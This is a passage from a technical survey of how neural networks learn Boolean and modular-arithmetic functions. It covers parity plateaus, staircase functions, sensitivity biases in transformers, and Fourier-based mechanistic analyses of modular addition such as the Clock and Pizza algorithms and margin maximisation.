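Several observations count against training being a blind random search, although such a search would produce a similar curve. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, whereas a random search sometimes would. Runs from the same starting weights finished at similar times even when trained on different examples. The largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily while the loss stayed flat.

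An idealised network shows how accuracy can plateau while training makes steady progress. Its inputs form k blocks of m bits, with one relevant bit in each. The network computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the k sums. If all weights start at 1, the gradient averaged over all inputs changes only the weights on the relevant bits. These weights share a value v, which obeys dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 4, v grows without limit as t approaches 1/2, but it is only 1.41 at t = 1/4. If each block has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant bits add noise of typical size 10 to the block's sum, and accuracy at t = 1/4 is still below 50.1%. The relevant weights reach 10 only after 99% of the time has passed. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k ≥ 3 and large enough blocks, the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

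When they trained on a fixed, smaller set of examples, the networks first memorised it and generalised much later, which is grokking.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that a network trained to compute a parity of k out of n bits can end up far simpler than the network training had to start from. Once the k bits are known, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however large n is. To find the bits from gradients measured with error τ, the initial neurons must supply about n^(k−1)τ² independent directions, up to logarithmic factors. This second result counts neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights as one, and it applies to an idealised two-layer learner whose first layer cannot change while every measured gradient is zero.

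### Staircases of terms

A lone parity is hard partly because no smaller part of it correlates with the labels. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions that do supply such parts, for example

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂···x₁₀

Researchers trained the same five-layer network on the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ and on its last term alone, with 30 input bits. The network learned the sum almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the single term. During training on the sum, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output rose one after another, from x₁ up to the product of all ten bits.

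A function has the staircase property if every set of two or more bits with a non-zero coefficient contains a set with exactly one bit fewer that also has a non-zero coefficient. In the network that Abbe and colleagues analysed, each neuron squares its weighted input. A neuron can therefore compute (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂ from x₁ and x₂, and a neuron in the next layer can combine that product with x₃ in the same way. Training then has to find only one more bit out of at most 30 at each stage, whereas without the lower terms it must find the right set of ten bits among about 30 million possible sets.

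For functions with this property, Abbe and colleagues proved that learning takes time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and the ratio bound on the coefficients. Their proof is for a network with sparse random connections, trained one layer at a time. Barak and colleagues, however, found deeper networks that learned a parity when all layers were trained together but stayed at chance accuracy when trained layer by layer.

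*The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the condition. The terms need only have an order in which each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The majority of three bits fails the stricter condition because it has no two-bit terms, but it meets this one because x₁, x₂ and x₃ can come first, and x₁x₂x₃ then adds no new bits. The paper proves that this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks in the training regime it analyses. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a further generalisation called leap complexity, which is the largest number of new bits any term must add under the best ordering. It is 1 for the majority of three bits and k for a single parity of k bits.

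The staircase is easier to learn than the lone parity, even though it has ten Fourier terms and the parity has one, so a sparse spectrum is not what makes a function easy to learn.

### Sensitivity in transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes a sequence in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the sequence. An LSTM, an older design, reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory.

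In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs before and after training. Sensitivity here is the share of single-bit flips that change the output, which is half for a random Boolean function. Transformers with weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 were mostly far below that level, and far below LSTMs with weights drawn the same way. With the usual starting weights, both were low and transformers were somewhat lower. The researchers also trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers fitted the data with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did.

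The difference affected generalisation. On the parity of four bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples, transformers generalised perfectly even when up to a fifth of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the training set but stayed near chance on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised and transformers did not. An LSTM can compute that function with one bit of memory that flips whenever it reads a −1. The LSTMs therefore learned a function of degree 40 but failed on one of degree 4, so low degree does not make a function easy for every architecture.

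Bhattamishra and colleagues warned that the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers succeed on sparse parities. They also found that models trained on real sentiment-classification data did not consistently converge to lower sensitivity.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the bias against sensitive functions to the architecture. Because attention averages over n positions, changing one bit normally changes the result at other positions by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation can amplify this small change because it divides activations by their standard deviation, which may be tiny. As inputs get longer, a highly sensitive transformer with bounded weights depends on this amplification, which a slight change to the weights usually destroys.

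Their theorem covers transformers whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers and whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. In the limit of long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights produces a mean squared change in the output of at least the average sensitivity divided by 2n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. This bound falls to zero if average sensitivity grows more slowly than n. Because larger sets count for more in average sensitivity, the bound is useful only for functions with substantial Fourier weight on sets whose size is proportional to n.

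Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer. Solutions for majority and for copying the first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility increased little with input length. The theorem describes the loss around a solution but does not prove that training will fail to find it.

### Low average sensitivity without easy learning

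The parity of four bits out of 40 has average sensitivity 4, but finding it still requires picking out one of 91,390 sets of four bits. A 2026 result gives a more surprising example with an average sensitivity of only 1, the function that returns the first bit of its input.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, counted the inputs with sensitivity zero, where no single flip changes the output, instead of using average sensitivity. They drew the weights of a transformer with width D and L layers uniformly from a bounded region, with the position encodings fixed. They proved that, with probability 1, the resulting function has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs for every sufficiently large input length N. A transformer with weights drawn this way therefore almost surely fails, on long enough inputs,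 to compute any function with fewer zero-sensitivity inputs than this bound. Here, a transformer computes a function if its score is above a fixed positive margin when the correct output is "yes" and below minus that margin when it is "no".

| Function of N bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Random transformers on long enough inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | none | almost surely fail |
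| First bit | 1 | none | almost surely fail |
| Majority | about 0.8√N | nearly all, for large N | not ruled out |

The weights that keep computing parity or the first bit at arbitrarily large input lengths form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has probability zero of hitting them, although such weights can exist. At a fixed length, the weights that compute either function may still occupy a region with positive volume. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers reliably learned to return the first bit at moderate lengths.

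The theorem also doesn't specify the length at which failure begins. For a width of 512 and six layers, the number of zero-sensitivity inputs it guarantees exceeds the total number of strings until the length N reaches about 312, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter strings.

All of this assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. In practice, engineers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that for any fixed weights and any ε above zero, a transformer fails on every non-constant function, including majority, at large enough lengths. With six layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, their bound on the effect of one bit is a constant times 10³⁰/N, so the proof does not guarantee failure at realistic lengths.

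The proofs concern random weights, which training then changes. Kövér and colleagues argue that the starting distribution still constrains what training can reach, and they observed that trained transformers kept the bias toward low sensitivity. This observation is evidence about training, but it does not extend the theorem to trained networks.

### Degree and generalisation

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connected the Fourier spectrum to how well a transformer performs on new inputs. Part of their upper bound on the transformer's error grows as ωd³, where ω is the number of Fourier terms and d is the degree. Raising the degree from 1 to 5 with the same number of Fourier terms makes that part of the bound 125 times larger.

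The bound applies to functions whose terms all have the same degree and positive coefficients, with no more terms than input bits. It also assumes that the learned network fits its training data exactly and is no larger in weight norm, and no more fragile, than a hand-built transformer. The networks trained in the experiments met this assumption easily, with weight norm and fragility both about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built transformer's. The gap between training and test performance also grew faster than linearly with degree, as predicted.

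For ten pairs of bits out of 20, the bound was informative with 8,192 training examples only when one of its terms was estimated from measurements. The fully mathematical version needs about two billion examples, but only 1,048,576 different 20-bit strings exist.

Intermediate steps can remove the difficulty of high degree. To compute the parity of a long string, a transformer can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, reading each result back as input, so that each step multiplies only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that solutions learned with this method remained robust at lengths around 300. Lintilhac and Shaikh derived an upper bound on error that grows linearly with length when the transformer writes intermediate steps and exponentially when it answers at once. An upper bound does not prove that answering at once must fail.

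### Recovering hidden variables

The results so far concern networks' outputs. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) asked whether a low-degree bias could also determine what a network represents internally. In their model, d hidden bits z generate the observed bits x through an invertible function, and the network must solve many tasks that depend on x. It can solve each task directly or first compute a shared representation of d bits. A solution's total degree is the sum of the degrees of all its functions, including those that compute each bit of the representation from x and those that compute each task from the representation. In this model, a low-degree bias means that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree.

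Two hidden bits can be represented as (z₁, z₂) or as (z₁, z₁z₂), and both representations contain the same information. The task z₁ + 2z₂ has degree 1 on the first representation but degree 2 on the second, where z₂ is the product of the two represented bits. A randomly chosen task with all of the terms z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ has degree 2 on both. If some tasks are drawn from those of degree 1 in z₁ and z₂, the true variables give the lower average degree. The representation is computed only once, so the complexity of computing it becomes negligible per task as the number of tasks grows.

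The general theorem assumes that each task is drawn by first choosing a degree limit from 1 to d, with every limit having non-zero probability, and then choosing uniformly among the functions within that limit. It also assumes that every combination of hidden bits occurs in the data. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the representation with the lowest complexity recovers the hidden bits up to order and sign. With a single task, a shared representation is never less complex than a direct solution. If tasks are drawn uniformly from all functions, every representation that preserves the information has the same average complexity.

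The conclusion also depends on the architecture, which may make functions other than parities easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues proved that the conclusion still holds if the building blocks change in a way that preserves degree, but that some other changes lead to representations that mix the hidden bits. In experiments, they replaced half of the ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero, with identity or squaring functions. This improved predictions outside the training range for polynomials and moving objects. These results support the idea that architecture matters, but the experiments didn't check whether a network recovered the hidden variables.

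A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes training minimises the summed degree of a network's internal pieces. Experiments showing that trained networks favour low-degree functions do not establish this, because a direct solution and one with a shared representation can compute the same function.

### One parity, several mechanisms

Several of the networks above compute the same parity in different ways, but the Fourier spectrum is the same whether a network counts bits or multiplies them. One architecture that Barak and colleagues trained has a single neuron with a sine-wave activation. It can add up the relevant bits, which determines the number c of them that equal −1, and then evaluate cos(πc). Another of their architectures multiplies k weighted sums, each of which can pick out one relevant bit. A transformer that writes intermediate results can multiply in one bit at a time.

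Lintilhac and Shaikh's hand-built transformer uses another method. Its first attention layer averages the bits of each parity, a small network converts each average into +1 or −1 (or an equivalent pair of values), and a second attention layer adds the results with the right coefficients. They also trained simplified transformers of about 1,000 parameters and looked for the same steps. In most of them, some rows of the attention matrix picked out the bits of individual Fourier terms. In one network, two rows clearly matched x₉x₁₄x₁₇ and x₃x₈x₁₁, but the third and smallest term was harder to identify. That network also converted averages to parities with an oscillating function, as the hand-built version does. Such close matches were rare, and the learned solutions often worked quite differently from the hand-built one.

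## Controlled experiments on modular addition

Addition modulo a prime is the task where researchers have come closest to working out the algorithm a trained network uses. The addition table for p = 113 has only 12,769 entries, so researchers can run a network on every input and compute exact Fourier coefficients for each of its parts.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this table. The network maps each of the two inputs to an embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers. Attention combines the embeddings, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result. The network then gives each of the 113 candidate answers a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. It trained on 30% of the table and soon fitted those examples, but it generalised to the rest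 only after about 10,000 passes over the training examples, a clear case of grokking.

Each coordinate of the embedding is a function on the numbers 0 to 112, so it has a Fourier expansion. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much weight in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotation. For each frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

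1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). By the addition formulas, the first is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the second is a similar sum of products.
3. For each candidate c, the output weights turn these two values into cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights.
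4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

One can picture a point moving a steps around a circle, then b more, then c back. The cosine is largest when the point ends where it started, which happens when c is the correct answer.

An example with p = 5 shows why several frequencies help. If a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer is 2.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
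|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With p = 5, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, by a margin of 0.69. With p = 113, the margin would be only 0.0015, because neighbouring numbers are much closer together on the circle. Summing all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the right answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every other answer a score of −1/2. The trained network is between these extremes, with five frequencies. If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score 2.59.

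A function that gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to all others puts equal weight on every frequency, so the task does not require a sparse spectrum. The trained network uses one of many small sets of frequencies that would have worked.

### Ablations in the Fourier basis

Periodic embeddings only suggest that the network uses the proposed algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the later steps. They found that the matrix of weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits differs by less than 0.55% from a sum of ten terms, one cosine and one sine in c for each of the five frequencies. The logits therefore depend on the neurons almost entirely through ten directions in activation space. If the network uses this algorithm, the activity along those directions should be cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explained between 93% and 98% of its variance.

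They then overwrote parts of the network. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with quadratic formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
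| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions of neuron activity | 5.27 |

Accuracy is practically perfect at all the losses near 10⁻⁷, so the improvements among them are tiny changes in confidence. Still, these improvements suggest that the discarded parts were noise. The last row is the strongest evidence, since the network does worse than guessing without those ten directions.

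Removing a frequency from the logits tests only which function the network computes, because the logits are its output. The edits to the neurons change an intermediate step, so they provide evidence about how the network computes that function.

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the logit ablations throughout training. When they kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. When they removed the five, the training loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes, so the network was already relying on them while its test accuracy was still poor. The abrupt improvement came at about 9,400 passes, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing what remained of the memorised solution. These measures require the frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have used them to predict this transition.

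Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found a similar solution in a plain recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The network used six frequencies. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing them cumulatively cut it to 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four and chance after all six. Nanda and colleagues, who measured loss instead of accuracy, had found that all five of their network's frequencies mattered.

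*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic features, and the trigonometric identities that combine them, in a diffusion model that performs modular addition on images.

### Multiplying without a multiplier

Step 2 requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but neurons do not multiply their inputs together. Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden layer contains these products but did not explain how its neurons produce them.

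The explanation is simplest for neurons that square their input. Let a neuron receive cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ shifts both waves by the same amount. Its output is

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 1 + cos(w(a − b)) + ½cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

The last term contains the sum a + b, but four unwanted terms come with it. To get rid of most of them, let the neuron contribute to the logit for c with weight cos(wc + 2φ), and average over many neurons whose phases cover the circle evenly. The first two terms of the square do not contain φ, so after multiplication by cos(wc + 2φ) they average to zero. For the other three, the product cos(A + 2φ)cos(B + 2φ) averages to half of cos(A − B). What remains is

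½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The algorithm needs the first term. Three neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees give exactly the same average as many neurons.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this arrangement in trained weights. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table modulo 23. The network had no embedding and took one-hot inputs, with a separate input for each number. Each neuron's input and output weights followed cosines of a single frequency, and the output phase was twice the input phase, as the weight cos(wc + 2φ) requires. Among neurons of the same frequency, the phases covered the circle almost evenly, which He and colleagues call phase symmetry. All 11 frequencies were present, and the cosines had similar amplitudes in every neuron.

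Adding the formula above over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the total score for each candidate:

score(c) = −½ + (p/4)·[c = a + b] + (p/8)·[c = 2a] + (p/8)·[c = 2b]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the right answer 7 scores 5.25, 6 and 8 each score 2.375, and the other twenty numbers score −0.5. He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function because it has extra peaks at 2a and 2b. These peaks do not change the prediction, and larger weights widen the gap between them and the peak at the right answer.

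The false peaks arise because both inputs share one phase. If a neuron instead shifts a by φ and b by an independent phase ψ, and its output phase is φ + ψ, then averaging over both phases leaves only ½cos(w(a + b − c)). Gromov gave explicit weights that work this way in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), with random phases subject to a constraint.

Trained networks usually have ReLU neurons rather than neurons that square their input. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. Phase symmetry cancels the x/2 term, and the |x|/2 term takes the place of the square, since both give the same output for x and −x. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in a finished network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴. It fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with x or x³, which change sign when x does. This test is evidence about the mechanism because the derivation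 predicts which replacements will work.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, gave the corresponding calculation for ReLU. With u = w(a + b)/2,

∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running once round the circle

A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum, much as one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Yip and colleagues measured the error of this sum in one network trained modulo 59 and got between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. These limits were much looser, between 48% and 70%, but even a loose limit is hard to obtain without some understanding of the neurons. They then checked 151 networks and found that in 100 of them, every neuron had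 matching input and output frequencies. The measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

### Clock and Pizza

A little trigonometry turns the three cosines left by the squaring neurons into a single product:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU neurons give the same expression, up to a constant, with |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in place of the square. The logits here depend on both a + b and a − b, whereas in step 4 of the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed, they depend only on a + b.

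Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, treated these as two algorithms. They call the first the Clock, since it adds two angles the way one adds hours. The second, the Pizza, starts from the same two points on a circle but takes their midpoint. That midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the disc into slices. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. The Pizza does worse on pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints all fall close to the centre, where the lines meet.

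Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention. In the other, attention was constant, so it simply added the two embeddings. Both reached perfect accuracy, and both had embeddings that formed circles. Several measurements told them apart:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between a logit's gradients for the two embeddings | 99.4% | 33.4% |
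| Spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row is a test for multiplication. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect, so the gradients match. In a product, the effect of changing one factor depends on the other, so the gradients usually differ. The second row is a test of whether the correct logit depends on a − b, as it does for the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

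*The Clock and the Pizza* mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. The measurements switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like as the share of learned attention grew, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. These comparisons covered only networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. Such networks made up 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones.

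Yip and colleagues then found that the outputs of a Pizza network can look like those of a Clock, so classifying a network by its outputs alone can identify the wrong algorithm. In their main example, a constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. For the part of the logits that came from the absolute values, the Pizza formula was better, with 99% against 85%. The difference came from a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the correct logit when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weak.

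In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division between Clocks and Pizzas. They looked at the inputs to all neurons of a given frequency together. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, these inputs would form a circle. If each neuron uses the same phase for a and b, they fill a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the two phases are independent, they form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that here needs four dimensions. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and found that its neuron inputs formed a disc, with more than 99% of their variance in two dimensions.

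Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four types. Networks with learned attention and those with constant attention had similar distributions of phases, and most neurons in both used nearly the same phase for a and b. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added, formed a torus. The disc is a special case of the torus, since adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into a disc. The researchers therefore regard all four types as versions of one algorithm.

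Their data still show some difference between the two kinds of attention. In networks with learned attention, a few neurons also receive a term that depends on a + b, so attention does a small part of the multiplying. Across many networks, the gradient measure also had clearly different, though overlapping, distributions for the two types. The disc in the original network is good evidence that its neurons do most of the multiplying, which the Clock description does not allow for. Whether attention's small contribution makes this a separate algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm should specify.

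### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a common, higher-level description. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders for several moduli, no two of which share a factor, determine the number modulo their product. Suppose a number modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and the second allows 4, 9 and 14, so the number is 14. Each list is a coset, and the answer is the intersection of the two cosets.

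A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues defined approximate ones. For example, the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied uses frequency 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59, each step of 7 advances the wave by only 1/59 of a full turn. A wave that peaks at 0 is therefore almost as high at 7 and 52, and slightly lower at 14 and 45. It is positive on the 29 numbers within 14 such steps of the peak. A set like this, made of equal steps on either side of a centre, is an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set. Because different frequencies use different step sizes, only the right answer is near the centre of all the sets.

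McCracken and colleagues proved that a first-layer neuron with this sinusoidal form is active only on an approximate coset. They acknowledge that the proof is simple because any sinusoid meets the definition, so the theorem adds little to the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal. That finding has broad support. When they replaced neurons with fitted sinusoids in networks of one to four hidden layers, over a grid of learning rates and weight penalties, accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of the settings. In transformers, the fits for layers after the first also needed terms in a + b.

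Composite moduli are a better test of the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With modulus 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets disproportionately often, which suggests that exact cosets have some advantage. But networks often learned just one such frequency alongside several ordinary ones, and neurons using the two kinds of frequency behaved alike.

The intersection picture also leads to an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose m frequencies are random and have equal weight, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every other answer by more than δm, provided that

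m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 11.37/2.447 = 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The same settings require six frequencies for n = 113 and only 13 for n = 1,000,000, because the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n.

In the proof, a wrong answer scores almost m only if all m waves are near their peaks there. Each additional frequency makes this much less likely, while the number of wrong answers to rule out grows only in proportion to n. The proof approximates cosines by parabolas and simplifies a factorial, so the formula is an estimate, not a strict guarantee. With the exact factorial, the estimated chance of failure for n = 59 is about 1.6% with five frequencies and 6% with four. McCracken and colleagues also counted frequencies in networks trained with moduli up to several thousand,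 and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve.

### All frequencies or only a few

The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies, whereas Nanda's transformer used five out of 56. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to the architecture. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learn every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful.

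With one-hot inputs, each neuron has a separate weight for every number, and its starting weights largely determine which frequency it ends up with. If the frequencies of 512 neurons are more or less independent, it is practically certain that each of the 11 frequencies has at least one neuron. Using all frequencies also gives the widest possible margin between right and wrong answers.

A shared embedding removes this independence. A neuron can use a frequency only if the embedding contains it, and once it does, every neuron can use that frequency without any addition to the embedding. A penalty on large weights would then favour a few strong frequencies over many weak ones, and by the logarithmic estimate a few are enough. A first hidden layer might play the same role for the layers above it. This account is plausible but untested. McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why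 the switch occurs, and their estimate gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which does not imply that training will stop at that number.

### What the basis could not supply

The Fourier basis made these networks tractable by letting researchers sort hundreds of neurons into a few groups, one per frequency, and identify which quantities to look for inside each group and which directions to remove. But the same list of frequencies is compatible with multiplication in attention, with neurons that share a phase for both inputs, and with neurons that do not. To distinguish these methods, researchers needed the phases of the weights, the gradients, the shape of the neuron inputs and the effect of swapping the non-linear function. Nanda's ablations would not have been enough, since all these methods produce cosines and sines of w(a + b) in the hidden layer.

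The researchers also knew in advance which group to use, because the task was addition modulo p. Networks grok multiplication modulo p too, but their weights are spread over all frequencies under the Fourier transform that works for addition. Earlier work had suggested that these networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the spectrum was dense because the transform used the wrong basis.

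The non-zero numbers modulo a prime p form a group under multiplication, and each is a power of a single number g. Modulo 7, for example, g can be 3. Then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which wrap round at p − 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes a transformer that multiplies by adding these exponents on a circle. Its embedding is sparse when expanded in waves over the exponents, and its neurons sort cleanly by frequency.

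The two bases are as mismatched as they could be. A single non-constant complex wave over the exponents, set to 0 at the number 0, has additive Fourier coefficients of equal size at all p − 1 non-zero frequencies. To find the right basis, one has to know or guess which group operation the network has learned.

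## Why training produces Fourier components

Any network's weights can be written as a sum of sines and cosines, but the sum is short only if the weights are periodic, and modular addition doesn't require periodic weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that adds perfectly without them, using a lookup table built from neurons that square their input. For each pair (a, b), one neuron adds the signals for a and b and another subtracts them. A quarter of the difference between the two squares is 1 when both numbers are present and 0 otherwise, and the output weights add that value to the score for the correct answer. Each weight vector is non-zero for only one number, so all its Fourier coefficients have the same size.

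The lookup table takes 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71, so it doesn't fit in most networks researchers train. Even in a network large enough to hold it, some training objectives favour periodic weights.

### The largest margin

A network's margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, on the pair where this difference is smallest. Doubling all the weights raises the margin without changing any prediction, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. Morwani and colleagues considered networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. They proved that every such network with the largest possible margin has three properties:

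- Each neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer c are cosines of one shared frequency, with equal amplitudes.
- The phase of the output weights is the sum of the two input phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first replaces the highest wrong score with the average wrong score, so that the neurons' contributions simply add up. Averaged over all pairs, a neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w contributes

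(2p/(p − 1)) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), with j running over the non-zero frequencies

Each term is a product of three coefficients, so the sum of the terms is largest when a neuron puts all its weight on one frequency. If it splits its squared weight evenly between two frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

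All frequencies are equally good by this measure. But the true margin can equal the average only if every wrong answer gets the same score, and that requires cosines at every frequency. He and colleagues measured the benefit of using more frequencies in networks modulo 23 with hand-set weights. With 128 neurons of fixed size, the average loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all eleven.

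The theorem also depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's full weight vector and add up the results. A squaring neuron's contribution to the scores also grows as the cube of its length, so dividing the same total among more neurons does not lower the scores. With the usual sum of squares, a single large neuron would give the highest average margin, and this proof would fail.

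An earlier theorem shows that as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the penalised training loss approach the largest margin. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds such a network, so Morwani and colleagues checked by training 500-neuron networks on arithmetic modulo 71. With squaring neurons and the cubic penalty, almost all of each neuron's input weight ended up on one frequency. With ReLU neurons and the usual penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, the share was typically about 90%.

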